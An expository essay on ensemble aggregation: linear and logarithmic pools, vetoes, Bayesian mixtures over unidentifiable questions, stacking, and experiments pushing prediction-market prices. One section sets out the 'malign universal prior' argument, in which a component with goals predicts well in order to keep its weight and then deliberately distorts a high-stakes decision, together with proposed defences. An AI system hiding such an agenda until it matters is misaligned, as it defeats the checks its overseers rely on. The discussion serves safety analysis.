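# Whether One Privileged Component Can Dictate What an Ensemble Believes

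## What an ensemble believes and what it means to dictate it

An ensemble combines several beliefs into one. A forecasting team averages its members' probabilities. A statistician assigns probabilities to rival hypotheses and averages their predictions, weighted by those probabilities. A betting market turns many traders' orders into one price. A logical inductor, a theoretical reasoning algorithm, prices mathematical sentences in much the same way. Some large neural networks use a router to send each piece of text to a few of their many subnetworks, called experts, and then add up the results.

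The parts of an ensemble rarely have equal weight. One hypothesis may start with most of the credence, or one trader may own most of the money. When the dominant part is wrong about something that evidence bears on, the evidence can usually expose the error. But some questions never receive any evidence, and for those it is much less clear what stops the dominant part from dictating the ensemble's answer.

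A component is a part of an ensemble that has its own output, such as a hypothesis, a trader, an expert network or a whole model. The aggregation rule turns the components' outputs into the ensemble's output. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which combines the forecasts of language models, defines it as a deterministic function from a list of probabilities to a single probability. A component's weight is the number that sets how much it counts in the aggregation rule, and a privileged component has much more weight than the others.

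### Ten components, two rules

For example, an ensemble might have ten components that each assign a probability to "yes" on the same yes-or-no question. The first has weight 0.8 and assigns 0.9. The other nine split the remaining 0.2 equally, about 0.022 each, and all assign 0.1.

The simplest aggregation rule is the linear pool, the weighted average of the probabilities. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace it to a 1961 paper by Stone, or even to Laplace. Here it gives

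0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The main alternative is the logarithmic pool, a weighted geometric mean. It raises each probability to the power of the component's weight, multiplies the results together, does the same for "no", and rescales the two products so that they add up to one:

- yes: 0.9^0.8 × 0.1^0.2 ≈ 0.580
- no: 0.1^0.8 × 0.9^0.2 ≈ 0.155
- pooled probability of yes: 0.580 / (0.580 + 0.155) ≈ 0.79

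*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a more intuitive description of the same calculation, in which the logarithmic pool averages log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), while the linear pool averages probabilities. The log odds of 0.9 are about 2.2 and those of 0.1 are about −2.2. Their weighted average is 0.6 × 2.2 ≈ 1.32, which converts back to a probability of 0.79.

So far the two rules nearly agree. They give different results when a component's probability is close to zero, because log odds approach minus infinity as the probability approaches zero, while the probability itself can't go below zero. The table keeps the privileged component at 0.9 and changes only the small ones.

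| The nine small components | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| all at 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| one at 0.001, eight at 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| all at 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| one at 0, eight at 0.1 | 0.74 | 0 |

In the last row, a component with about 2% of the weight overrides all the others, including the one with 80%. This happens because zero raised to any positive power is zero, and one zero factor makes the whole product zero. *Distributed Bayesian Filtering using Logarithmic Opinion Pool for Dynamic Sensor Networks* (2017) calls this each agent's "veto power" and credits the observation to a 1986 review by Genest and Zidek.

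Any weight above zero is enough for a veto, but the size of the weight matters a great deal for anything short of one. One small component would have to give a probability of roughly 2 × 10⁻²⁷ to pull the pool from 0.79 down to 0.5 if the other eight kept giving 0.1. A component with more weight can pull the pool down with a much less extreme probability. For example, *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) pools 0.001 and 0.5 at equal weights and gets about 0.03, where the linear pool would give 0.25.

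Two components can also veto opposite answers, one giving "yes" a zero and the other giving "no" a zero. Both products are then zero and can't be rescaled into probabilities. Dietrich and List avoid the problem by allowing only probability functions that give every possible state of the world more than zero, and the sensor-network paper makes a similar assumption. Peng and colleagues handle it by convention. If any forecast is 0 and none is 1, the result is 0. If any forecast is 1 and none is 0, the result is 1. If both occur, the result is 0.5. They apply this convention to all their aggregation rules, so a designer can evidently add a veto to a rule whose formula doesn't contain one.

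The logarithmic pool also matters outside panels of forecasters. Many neural networks end by computing a score, called a logit, for each possible output and converting these scores to probabilities with the softmax function. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that such a network performs logarithmic pooling whenever its logits are a sum of contributions from several parts. Softmax turns finite scores into probabilities above zero, so a strict veto requires a score of minus infinity, though a very negative score is close enough for most purposes.

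### Questions that nothing will settle

A question is unsettled for a system if no data, proof or payout that the system will ever receive favours one answer over the others. The same question can be unsettled for one ensemble and easy for another with better instruments.

The clearest examples are independent sentences in mathematics, which a given set of axioms neither proves nor refutes. The continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers, is independent of the standard axioms of set theory. A reasoner that learns only from proofs in those axioms will never see it proved or refuted, but still needs to assign it a probability. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues showed in *Logical Induction* (2016) that a logical inductor's probability for an independent sentence does not converge to 0 or 1, so the limit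 could be any value in between.

The statistical counterpart is a parameter that the data cannot identify. Suppose a scale records only the combined weight of parcels and their packaging. A thousand readings will give a very good estimate of the total but cannot show how much of it is packaging. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes the general case by dividing the unknowns into two groups. Once the first group is known (here, the total), the data add nothing to prior knowledge about the second (here, the packaging's share).

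Data can still move a belief about a parameter they don't identify. If the statistician assumes beforehand that heavy parcels tend to come in heavy boxes, a large total will raise the estimate for the box. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that this kind of learning occurs in models with both identified and unidentified parameters, where the data inform the unidentified ones through the prior that links the two. The direction of the change depends on that prior. A second statistician with the opposite assumption would lower the estimate after the same scale reading, and no reading could show which of them was right.

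The last kind is an input unlike anything in training. A learned system still gives an output for it, but training never rewarded or penalised the components for their behaviour on such inputs. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026). Douven put yes-or-no questions from a prediction market to fifteen language models and compared their accuracy on questions that resolved before and after each model's training data ended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the earlier questions and 44% of the later ones. All eleven models with enough data for the comparison did worse on the later questions, probably because some of the earlier outcomes were in their training data.

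Douven's later questions were eventually answered, which made it possible to score them. This kind of question is therefore unsettled in a weaker sense than the other two. A strange input stays unsettled only until the system receives feedback about it, whereas an independent sentence can never be proved from the same axioms.

### Dictating, pulling and being indispensable

People who worry about one component's influence tend to run together three different relations it can have to the ensemble.

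A component dictates the answer to a question if it fixes that answer whatever the other components output. A standard condition in the pooling literature excludes this. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) requires that there be no single agent whose probabilities the consensus always matches "regardless of the agents' beliefs". The match must hold whatever the agents believe, so an ensemble whose answer happens to equal one component's may have no dictator. The way to find out is to hold that component's output fixed, vary all the others, and see whether the ensemble's answer changes.

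By this test, the component with weight 0.8 does not dictate the linear pool. If the other nine all switch to 0, the pool falls to 0.72, and if they all switch to 1, it rises to 0.92. The width of this narrow range, 0.2, is the combined weight of the other nine. It shrinks to zero only if the privileged component has a weight of 1, which is how Elkin and Pettigrew define a dictatorial linear pool in *Opinion Pooling*.

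In the logarithmic pool, the same weight of 0.8 does not stop the other nine components from pushing the result arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 if their probabilities are extreme enough. If their probabilities must stay between 0.01 and 0.99, the result stays between 0.70 and 0.94, close to the linear pool's band. The protection a large weight gives therefore depends on the pooling rule and on how extreme the other components' probabilities can be. A component with a veto can dictate the ensemble's answer even with almost no weight, but it can only force an answer of 0 or 1, not an intermediate value such as 0.7.

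Pulling is the ordinary kind of influence, in which a change in the component's answer changes the ensemble's answer but the other components still count. In a linear pool, the strength of the pull is the component's weight. If the privileged component has a weight of 0.8 and its answer drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the pool's answer drops by 0.08.

Lee and colleagues describe the linear pool as equivalent to a "random-dictatorship mechanism", which picks one component with probability equal to its weight and adopts that component's belief. This suggests that whether a component pulls the ensemble's belief or dictates it depends partly on how the ensemble uses that belief. An ensemble that reports 0.74 combines the beliefs of all its components. If it instead draws one component by lottery for each decision and acts on that component's output alone, its overall probabilities are the same, but the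 privileged component alone determines 80% of its decisions.

In the pooling literature, a component that dictates does so on every question, while the concern here is a component that might dictate only the unsettled ones. A linear pool with fixed weights can't produce that pattern, because a component with the same weight on every question dictates all of them or none. Dietrich and List explain that if a component's weight differs from event to event, the pooled numbers can stop being probabilities, because when A and B exclude each other, the number for "A or B" may no longer equal the sum of the numbers for A and B. If some ensemble does follow the evidence where there is any and a single component where there is none, then evidence must be changing the weights, or the components must be changing their answers in response to one another.

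A dictator is not always a mistake. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of an intelligence chief who starts from the same assumptions as the officers below and sees every report, while each officer sees only some. Averaging in the officers' opinions would add nothing the chief doesn't already know. But this defence depends on the chief having more evidence than the officers, and on an unsettled question there is no relevant evidence.

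A component is indispensable if the ensemble stops working properly without it. The usual test is ablation, which means removing or silencing the component to see what changes. If we remove the privileged component from the example and rescale the other nine weights, the pool drops from 0.74 to 0.1. The answer changes a lot but the ensemble still works as before, so the component was influential but not indispensable.

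A component can also be necessary for an ensemble to compute a result while having almost no influence on what that result is. The rules that Douven trained to combine language models need a number from all fifteen, however little a given model counts. When a model failed to return a usable probability, Douven had to substitute that model's average from the training set. Ablation alone would not reveal how little influence such a component has, because the ensemble would collapse whether the missing component was supplying the answer or only a required input.

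The same three tests apply to mixtures, markets, logical inductors, expert networks and panels of models. They check whether the privileged component determines the answer, how far it shifts the answer if it does not, and whether the system still works without it.

### Granted and earned weight

A component can get its weight in an ensemble in two ways. One is for a designer to set it. *ANCHOR* (2026), a method for extracting probabilities from language models, combines two probabilistic models in a linear pool. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2 when the underlying language model is Qwen2.5-32B, and 0.5 each when it is the larger Qwen2.5-72B. They are the same for every question.

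A component can also earn weight through its record. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two racegoers, Daniel and Fang, start with equal weights. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. Then both read in the newspaper that Sugar won. By a theorem that Elkin and Pettigrew take from Raiffa, when a linear pool updates on the news by Bayes' rule, each person's new weight is proportional to their old weight times the probability they had given to what happened. If Daniel had said 0.8 and Fang 0.2, this one prediction changes their weights from equal to 0.8 and 0.2, which makes Daniel as privileged as the heavy component in the first example.

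In a logarithmic pool, by contrast, updating every component on shared evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating, with the weights unchanged. Components therefore gain weight only if someone refits the pool.

Refitting seems worthwhile. Peng and colleagues learned weights from past questions and tested them on other questions. They used 1,121 pairs of language models, with each model weaker than the best one in its comparison group. With learned weights in a linear rule, 28% of the pairs matched or beat that best model, compared with 6% with equal weights. The learned weights did not have to add up to one, so some of the gain may come from rescaling the forecasts rather than from dividing influence better between the models.

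The weight a model earns can also depend more on how independent its errors are than on how accurate it is. In one of Douven's trained rules, a logistic regression, the size of a model's weight correlated with how independent its errors were of the other models' errors (0.48), but had almost no correlation with how well the model did alone (−0.08). Nine of the fifteen models received negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

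Some weights appear to reflect a model's performance but don't. *ANCHOR* includes a second scheme that is supposed to weight each of its two models by how well it accounts for the evidence. The exact calculation is intractable, so the method instead multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible outcomes. If those probabilities add up to one, the product is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. A model at 0.5 scores 0.25 and a model at 0.9 scores 0.09, so the undecided model gets about 74% of the weight, whatever its record.

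## Weighted mixtures: how settled data assigns power over unsettled questions

A Bayesian mixture is a linear pool whose weights change as evidence comes in. Each component is a hypothesis that gives a probability to every outcome the system might observe, and each starts with a prior weight. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) applies the horse-race rule after every outcome, multiplying each weight by the probability its component gave to that outcome and then dividing the results by their sum.

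The division affects all components equally, so it drops out when we compare two of them. For components A and B,

A's weight / B's weight, after the data = (A's weight / B's weight, before) × (probability A gave to the data / probability B gave to the data).

If A and B gave the same probability to everything that happened, the last fraction is 1 and the ratio of their weights doesn't change. If that holds for every pair of components, no weight ever changes. The components may still disagree about something nobody will ever observe, but that disagreement doesn't appear in the formula.

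Suppose A has weight 0.9 and B has weight 0.1. On an unsettled question, A assigns 0.95 to "yes" and B assigns 0.05. The mixture's belief is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

If A and B make the same predictions about every observable outcome, the belief is still 0.86 after a million outcomes. So whoever chose the starting weights permanently set how much each component counts on this question.

Now suppose A and B differ slightly on some other questions that do get answered. B gave each of twenty observed outcomes 1.2 times the probability that A did (0.6 against 0.5, for instance). One such outcome hardly matters, but twenty multiply B's odds relative to A by 1.2²⁰, or about 38.

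| Settled outcomes so far | Weight of A | Weight of B | Belief in "yes" on the unsettled question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 0.055 |

The mixture's belief falls from 0.86 to 0.22 although no outcome bore on the question. A still assigns 0.95 and B still assigns 0.05. Only their weights have changed, because B predicted the settled questions slightly better. If B keeps that advantage, its weight approaches 1 and the mixture's belief approaches 0.05 whatever A assigns, so B dictates the answer in the limit.

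This is reasonable only if skill on the settled questions carries over to the unsettled ones. A good record on rainfall is some reason to trust a forecaster about snow, but hardly any reason to trust them about the continuum hypothesis. The mixture doesn't distinguish these cases, because each component ties one way of predicting the observable outcomes to one answer on the unsettled question.

A designer could separate predictions from answers by adding the two missing combinations: a component that predicts like A but answers like B, and one that predicts like B but answers like A. If the starting weights treat the two matters as independent (0.81 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.09 for each new component), the belief again starts at 0.86. It stays there even as the same twenty outcomes move weight from A's way of predicting to B's. The earlier fall to 0.22 therefore came entirely from tying each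 way of predicting to one answer.

### A guarantee that covers only scored questions

The usual measure of a forecaster's error is the logarithmic loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Sterkenburg proves that on any sequence of outcomes, a Bayesian mixture's total loss exceeds that of any one component by at most ln(1/w), where w is that component's starting weight. This bound holds even if none of the components is true.

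The proof starts from the mixture's probability for the whole sequence, which is a weighted sum over the components. This sum is at least w times the probability that any component of weight w assigned. Taking −ln of both sides shows that the mixture's loss exceeds that component's loss by at most ln(1/w).

In the example, B starts with a weight of 0.1, so the mixture's loss can never exceed B's by more than ln 10 ≈ 2.30. After the twenty outcomes, the excess is 2.09, which is the logarithm of 8.1, the factor by which B's weight has grown. For every component at every point, the mixture's excess loss equals the logarithm of that component's weight growth. This also explains the bound, because a weight that starts at w can grow by a factor of at most 1/w before it reaches 1.

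But the total includes only predictions that the system could compare with an outcome, so an unsettled question adds nothing to it. If B's answer on that question were 0.5 or 0.999 instead of 0.05, the losses and the bound would be the same. The guarantee therefore gives no reason to prefer a belief of 0.22 to one of 0.86.

### When data fix a range but not a value

So far the unsettled question has had no connection to the data. More often the data bear on it but don't settle it, which statisticians call partial identification.

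Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, gives the example of an HIV survey of 787 people, with 699 negative tests, 52 positive tests and 36 missing results. The share of the sample with HIV would be 6.6% if all the missing results were negative and 11.2% if they were all positive. A larger survey would give better estimates of how many people test negative, test positive or have no result, but it still wouldn't show how many of the missing results were positive.

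The share of positives among the missing results is thus unidentified, like the packaging's share of the parcels. If the statistician starts by treating all possible shares of positives as equally probable, they remain equally probable after any amount of data.

However, Liao and Simoni (2013) point out in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* that the prior has no effect on the edges of the range that the data allow. It only determines which values inside the range are more probable, and it still does so with unlimited data. A privileged component could therefore hold the HIV estimate at 7% or 11%, but not at 30%.

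Data can also narrow the range for a quantity that nobody has measured. Packaging can't weigh more than the whole parcel, so weighing the parcel limits how heavy the packaging could be, even for a statistician who assumes no link between the two weights. Gustafson calls this indirect learning, and one of the paper's examples involves a measurement with unknown error rates. Suppose a medical test is better than chance and only 3% of its results are positive. Its false-positive rate then can't be above 3%. A statistician who had allowed for anything up to 15% can rule out most of that range without checking any of the results, though the prior still determines how probable each remaining value is.

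### Mixing in an assumption that no data can test

A statistician could also settle the HIV question by making the usual assumption that results are missing at random, meaning that people with missing results are as likely to be HIV-positive as everyone else. The estimate is then about 7%. We can't test this assumption from the survey, because we would need the missing results to do so.

Gustafson considers a statistician who is unsure about the assumption and so mixes two models, one with it and one without, at equal weights. After the survey data, the model with the assumption has a weight of 0.79 and the other has 0.21.

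The data favoured an untestable assumption by almost four to one because the models also differed on something the survey did measure, the share of results that would be missing. The prior for the model without the assumption made a missing share near one half the most probable, while the prior for the other model treated all shares as equally probable. The actual share was 4.6%, which the model with the assumption had predicted better. The number of missing results thus influenced the conclusion about whether people with missing results resembled everyone else. This is the packaging effect again, with real data and with priors that Gustafson chose to be neutral.

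More data would not correct this. If the missing share stayed at 4.6% in an infinitely large survey, the weight would settle at about 0.79, close to its current value. This limit depends on the starting weights and on how much prior probability density each model gave to the true values of the identified parameters. With equal starting weights in this example, the missing-at-random model can never end up below 0.4, so no amount of survey data could refute it.

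Gustafson works through several other cases, and the weights behave differently in each. Two of the models keep the same weight ratio after every possible dataset, as A and B do when they make the same predictions. In another pair, one model assumes that the records of a health outcome contain no errors. If the two models start with equal weights, this model's weight can get arbitrarily close to 1 but can't fall below 0.416, so the data can strongly support the assumption but can only weakly count against it.

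Even when an assumption is included only as a possibility, it can measurably increase error if it is false. In the HIV example, adding the assumption reduced the typical error by 16% across cases where it was true half the time, but raised it by 12% across cases where it was never true. In the example with recording errors, the reduction was 25% and the increase was 45%.

### Bayesian model averaging and stacking

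Statisticians call a mixture of models with Bayesian weights "Bayesian model averaging". The name is a little misleading, because with enough data one model usually gets nearly all the weight. Gustafson notes that if the data fully identified the models, the ratio of their weights would go to zero or infinity instead of settling in between.

A model's advantages multiply with each outcome. If one model gives each outcome 1% more probability than its rival does, its odds against that rival grow by a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 outcomes. It will soon have nearly all the weight, so its predictions will determine the mixture's on every unsettled question where the models differ.

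This can happen even when all the models are wrong. Suppose an event occurs on 60 out of 100 occasions. One component assigns it 0.8 every time and another assigns it 0.3 every time. Bayesian updating from equal weights favours the 0.8 component by more than 6,000 to 1, so the mixture's prediction is almost exactly 0.8. But a pool with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would predict 0.6, which matches the actual frequency. Bayesian updating favours the single component that best accounts for the data, even when a blend would predict better.

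Stacking chooses the weights that would have given the weighted average the best predictive score, usually on outcomes the component models did not see during fitting. The learned weights that Peng and colleagues used for pairs of language models follow the same general idea. In the example, stacking gives the 0.8 component a weight of 0.6 and the other component 0.4, however much data of this kind arrives.

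Stacking can therefore prevent one component from dictating the mixture's answer to an unsettled question. If the 0.8 component assigns 0.9 to "yes" on that question and its rival assigns 0.1, Bayesian model averaging gives almost exactly 0.9, while stacking gives 0.58.

That makes stacking more moderate, but its weights are not based on better information. The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are right for cancelling these two components' errors about one event, but there is no particular reason they should suit a different kind of question. When the components predict all the data alike, stacking also gives every set of weights the same score. The choice then depends on an incidental feature of the method, such as a penalty for unequal weights or the starting point of the software's search. Bayesian updating would keep the prior weights, which someone at least chose deliberately.

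### A hypothesis that predicts well until it matters

In all these cases, a component's answer to the unsettled question was incidental to its predictions. A more worrying possibility is that a hypothesis predicts well because doing so will get its answer accepted later. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this kind of argument in a 2016 blog post about the universal prior.

The universal prior comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. It is a mixture of roughly all the hypotheses that a computer program can express, and it halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. No computer can calculate it exactly, so it serves mainly as an ideal of reasoning. The weights depend on the language the programs are written in. Sterkenburg notes that many people see this dependence as a main challenge for the theory, and that for any two versions of the prior there are sequences on which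 their predictions never come to agree.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) restates Christiano's argument in more detail. The universal prior gives less weight to long programs but not to slow ones, so a short program that simulates an entire universe for billions of years can have a large weight. Xu estimates that it might take 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify a simple universe that can produce intelligent life, together with a rule for reading data out of it.

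The inhabitants of such a universe might discover that its physics is simple and conclude that their actions affect the universal prior. If they cared about what happens in other universes, they could work out where people use the prior for important decisions, and then try to make their universe output the data those people will see. Their program would predict well and keep its weight. When an important decision came up, they could change the output to get the decision they wanted.

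A more straightforward program simulates our universe and reads out the right sensor, but it has to specify which sensor, out of everything in the universe that a program could read. The other program doesn't have to contain that information, because its inhabitants can aim at places where someone is making an important decision with a version of the prior that favours them. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. If those guesses are right, the other program has an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits of program length, and programs with such inhabitants could have much of the weight.

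A natural objection is that a program which predicts correctly and then switches must be longer than one which only predicts correctly, so it should have less weight. Xu answers that nobody writes the switch into the program, which contains only the laws of a universe and a rule for reading it. The universe's inhabitants come up with the strategy themselves.

In the discussion of *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, a critic raises a harder objection, that the inhabitants can't see which part of their universe the program reads out. The critic argues that intelligence doesn't help them, because no one can guess an unknowable fact better than its probability distribution allows. Christiano replies that a camera on Earth is also a very unlikely thing for a program to read. The inhabitants could write their data in many places at once, perhaps including the most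 energetic events in their universe, and the data would only need a better chance of being read than the camera has. The two sides disagree about the ratio of two tiny fractions, which neither can calculate.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, doubts the argument for a different reason. It works only if understanding the prior well enough to control it takes much less computing power than using it. A commenter replies that such gaps are common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency.

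In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) accepts part of the argument after long scepticism. Solomonoff's method includes no assumption that it runs on a computer in the universe it predicts. Under the prior, the observations could just as well come from a dust cloud or the inside of a star, so the fact that they come from a decision-maker's sensors needs explaining. A simulation by beings interested in decision-makers would explain it. Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early and have plenty of spare computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about universes they can never visit. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

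Two commenters on Wyeth's post disagree about whether the loss guarantee rules out the attack. One argues that a mixture can't make many more errors than a good, short predictor among its components. The other answers that a hypothesis with goals can have an excellent average score and still choose when to be wrong.

The guarantee allows this. Suppose the straightforward program is 1,000 bits long. Its starting weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the mixture's total loss may exceed the program's by up to 1,000 × ln 2 ≈ 693. A prediction that gives the truth a 1% chance adds about 4.6 to the loss. The bound therefore allows about 150 such mistakes and doesn't restrict when they happen.

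The attack is limited because a hypothesis loses weight each time its distorted prediction is seen to fail. Suppose A is now the hypothesis whose predictions serve an agenda, B is the straightforward one, and they have predicted alike up to now. A has weight 0.9 and assigns 0.95 to "yes" on a question that matters, while B assigns 0.05. The mixture's belief is 0.86, as before. If the answer turns out to be "no", A's weight drops from 0.9 to 0.32, and a second failure of the same size would reduce it to 0.02. A can therefore determine one or two decisions, which is enough for the attack to succeed if one of them is irreversible.

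A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* makes the same point about penalties and suggests a defence. The attackers would have to deviate only in late, important cases, where the mixture would then contain two heavily weighted hypotheses that disagree. A cautious system could give less weight to its goals for periods with such disagreement, or report a range of answers instead of one number. This works only if the straightforward hypothesis still has enough weight for the disagreement to show.

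Another proposed defence is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones, since simulating a universe takes a long time. Xu thinks this might help but doubts it is enough, because a fast program can still contain a search that finds something with goals of its own. The post on benign induction adds that a program might skip the simulation and reason abstractly about what the aliens would do. One of its readers asks how such a program could know what to output without simulating them.

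The argument may not depend on the universal prior. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that a more general argument can replace the part that uses this prior. A review posted under Xu's essay lists the conditions under which a reasoner is vulnerable: it prefers simple explanations, considers hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and can work out what other civilisations might want. If the review is right, making the prior computable wouldn't remove the problem.

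Some questions stay unsettled only because the ensemble never takes the actions that would settle them. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions using a universal prior. A system that only predicts sees the next outcome whatever it expected, so a bad prior leads to a limited number of errors. AIXI, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. Under what the paper calls a dogmatic prior, most of the weight belongs to the hypothesis that any departure from a prescribed course of action leads to zero reward forever. This weight keeps AIXI on the prescribed course as long as that course goes tolerably well, so AIXI never tries the actions that would show whether the hypothesis is true.

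## Betting markets: what a wealthy trader can do to the price

A prediction market sells shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. People usually read a share price of 74 cents as a 74% probability. The traders are the components of this ensemble and the price is its belief. A trader's weight depends largely on money, because someone who can buy more shares can move the price further.

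The exact relationship between wealth and price depends on how traders bet. In the simplest model, they all follow the Kelly rule and stake the fraction of their wealth that makes it grow fastest over a long series of bets. A trader who believes the probability is p, when the price m is lower, spends a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on "yes" shares. A trader whose p is below m spends (m − p)/m on "no" shares, which cost 1 − m each and pay $1 if the event doesn't happen.

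Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) prove in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that if everyone bets by the Kelly rule, the two sides balance when the price equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, so a Kelly market is a linear pool.

### One round of betting

Suppose one trader has $800 and believes 0.9, while the other traders have $200 between them and all believe 0.1. The price is 0.74, the same as in the first example of a linear pool. At that price the rich trader spends 0.16/0.26 of their wealth, or $492, on "yes". The others spend 0.64/0.74 of theirs, or $173, on "no". Each side gets 665 shares, and the $665 they paid in total is enough to give the winners $1 per share.

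| | Rich trader | Other traders | Price of the next such question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bet | $800 | $200 | 0.74 |
| After a "yes" | $973 | $27 | 0.88 |
| After a "no" | $308 | $692 | 0.35 |

The last column assumes that nobody changes their mind. If the outcome is "no", the rich trader loses more than half of their money and most of their influence on the next price.

The payout multiplies each trader's wealth by the probability they gave to the outcome, divided by the probability implied by the price. For the rich trader after a "no", that is 0.1/0.26, which turns $800 into $308. Bayes' rule updates the weights in a mixture in the same way, so the mixture's guarantee on total loss also holds for the price.

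Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly traders who started with equal wealth and random beliefs, and who bet repeatedly on the same kind of event. After 15 rounds, in which the event had happened 10 times, the richest traders were those who put its probability near two-thirds. Although no trader's belief ever changed, the price closely followed the observed frequency of the event over 150 rounds.

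Wealth is a less reliable sign of accuracy when people bet in different ways. A Kelly bettor will eventually dominate other kinds of bettor who predict equally well or worse, but may also get richer than some who predict better. Attitudes to risk can also change how the price combines traders' beliefs. If the amount that traders are willing to risk doesn't depend on their wealth, the price becomes a logarithmic pool of their beliefs.

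### Traders who defer to the price

Full Kelly bets cause large swings in wealth, so many bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a trader with belief p who stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount at market price m bets like a full Kelly trader with belief λp + (1 − λ)m, which is closer to the price. For example, a trader whose belief is 0.1 and who stakes half the Kelly amount at a price of 0.74 bets like a full Kelly trader whose belief is 0.42.

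A trader's weight is then proportional to their wealth multiplied by λ. If the rich trader keeps making full Kelly bets while the others become more cautious, the price moves towards the rich trader's belief.

| Fraction of the Kelly amount that the others stake | Rich trader's weight | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.90 |

In the last row the rich trader dictates the price, even though other people still have a fifth of the money. The price would be 0.90 whatever they privately believed.

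This is hard to avoid because deferring to the price is usually sensible. In an online contest that Beygelzimer and colleagues cite, the plain average of all the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. In theory, a rational trader among other rational traders should set λ to zero, because the price already reflects at least as much information as any one person has. But the price is only that informative if somebody bets on their own information.

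Betting cautiously also weakens the effect of payouts. If everyone in the example stakes a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price is still 0.74, but a "no" outcome reduces the rich trader's wealth from $800 to about $702 instead of $308. It would take several such losses to reduce the trader's wealth as much as one loss at the full Kelly stake.

### Pushing 817 markets at random

In the Kelly model, the price settles immediately. Real traders need time to notice a wrong price, and they may think it reflects new information. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) tested this on Manifold, a site where anyone can open a market. Its users traded in mana, a play currency they could donate to charity at 100 mana to the dollar but could not cash out.

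Rasooly and Rozzi randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. They bought "yes" in one group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought "no" in another until it fell by 5 points, and left the third alone. The average market had 27 traders. They had excluded any market where moving the price this much would cost more than 200 mana, or about $2.

The pushes created a gap of 10 points between the "yes" and "no" groups. It shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so more than half of the effect of a small, random bet remained after two months. By then 46 of the markets had resolved, which moves a price to nearly 0 or 1 regardless of earlier bets. In the markets still open, the gap was 5.9 points.

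Some markets recovered better than others. For most features, Rasooly and Rozzi compared the markets above and below the median.

| Feature | Gap after a week, markets with more of it | Gap after a week, markets with less |
|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points |
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 5.3 (listed) | 7.7 (not listed) |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 |
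| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Total trading so far | 6.9 | 8.1 |

Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5% level, and the researchers couldn't assign these features at random. But all five differences are in the direction their model predicts. Busy markets have more people to correct a price, and a forecast on another site gives traders something to compare it with.

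In the model, traders who dislike risk and have limited money undo only part of someone else's bet, which may explain why the correction was incomplete. In a simulated market with 11 traders, the price recovered only about 40% of a push, even when nobody treated the price as information. With 61 traders, it recovered 82%. When traders adopted the price as their own belief, it did not recover at all, as in the last row of the fractional Kelly table.

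These results differ greatly from what earlier research suggested. Rasooly and Rozzi contrast them with a 1998 experiment by Colin Camerer, who placed large bets at racetracks and cancelled them before the race. The effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. Racetrack bettors learn the result very soon and may largely agree on what the odds should be, while many Manifold traders had to wait months and had little information besides the market price.

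Play money might also have made Manifold's traders careless, so Rasooly and Rozzi ran a second experiment when the site introduced Sweepcash, a currency that users could redeem for dollars at roughly one to one. They pushed prices up or down by 4 points in 110 markets, at an average cost of $15.72. The 8-point gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down fell to 5.9 points after a day and 4.6 after six days. Manifold then closed these markets, which ended the experiment.

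This recovery was faster than in the first experiment, but real money may not be the reason, because the Sweepcash markets were also busier than the average mana market. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, the gap had shrunk by 51% in the mana markets and 43% in the Sweepcash ones.

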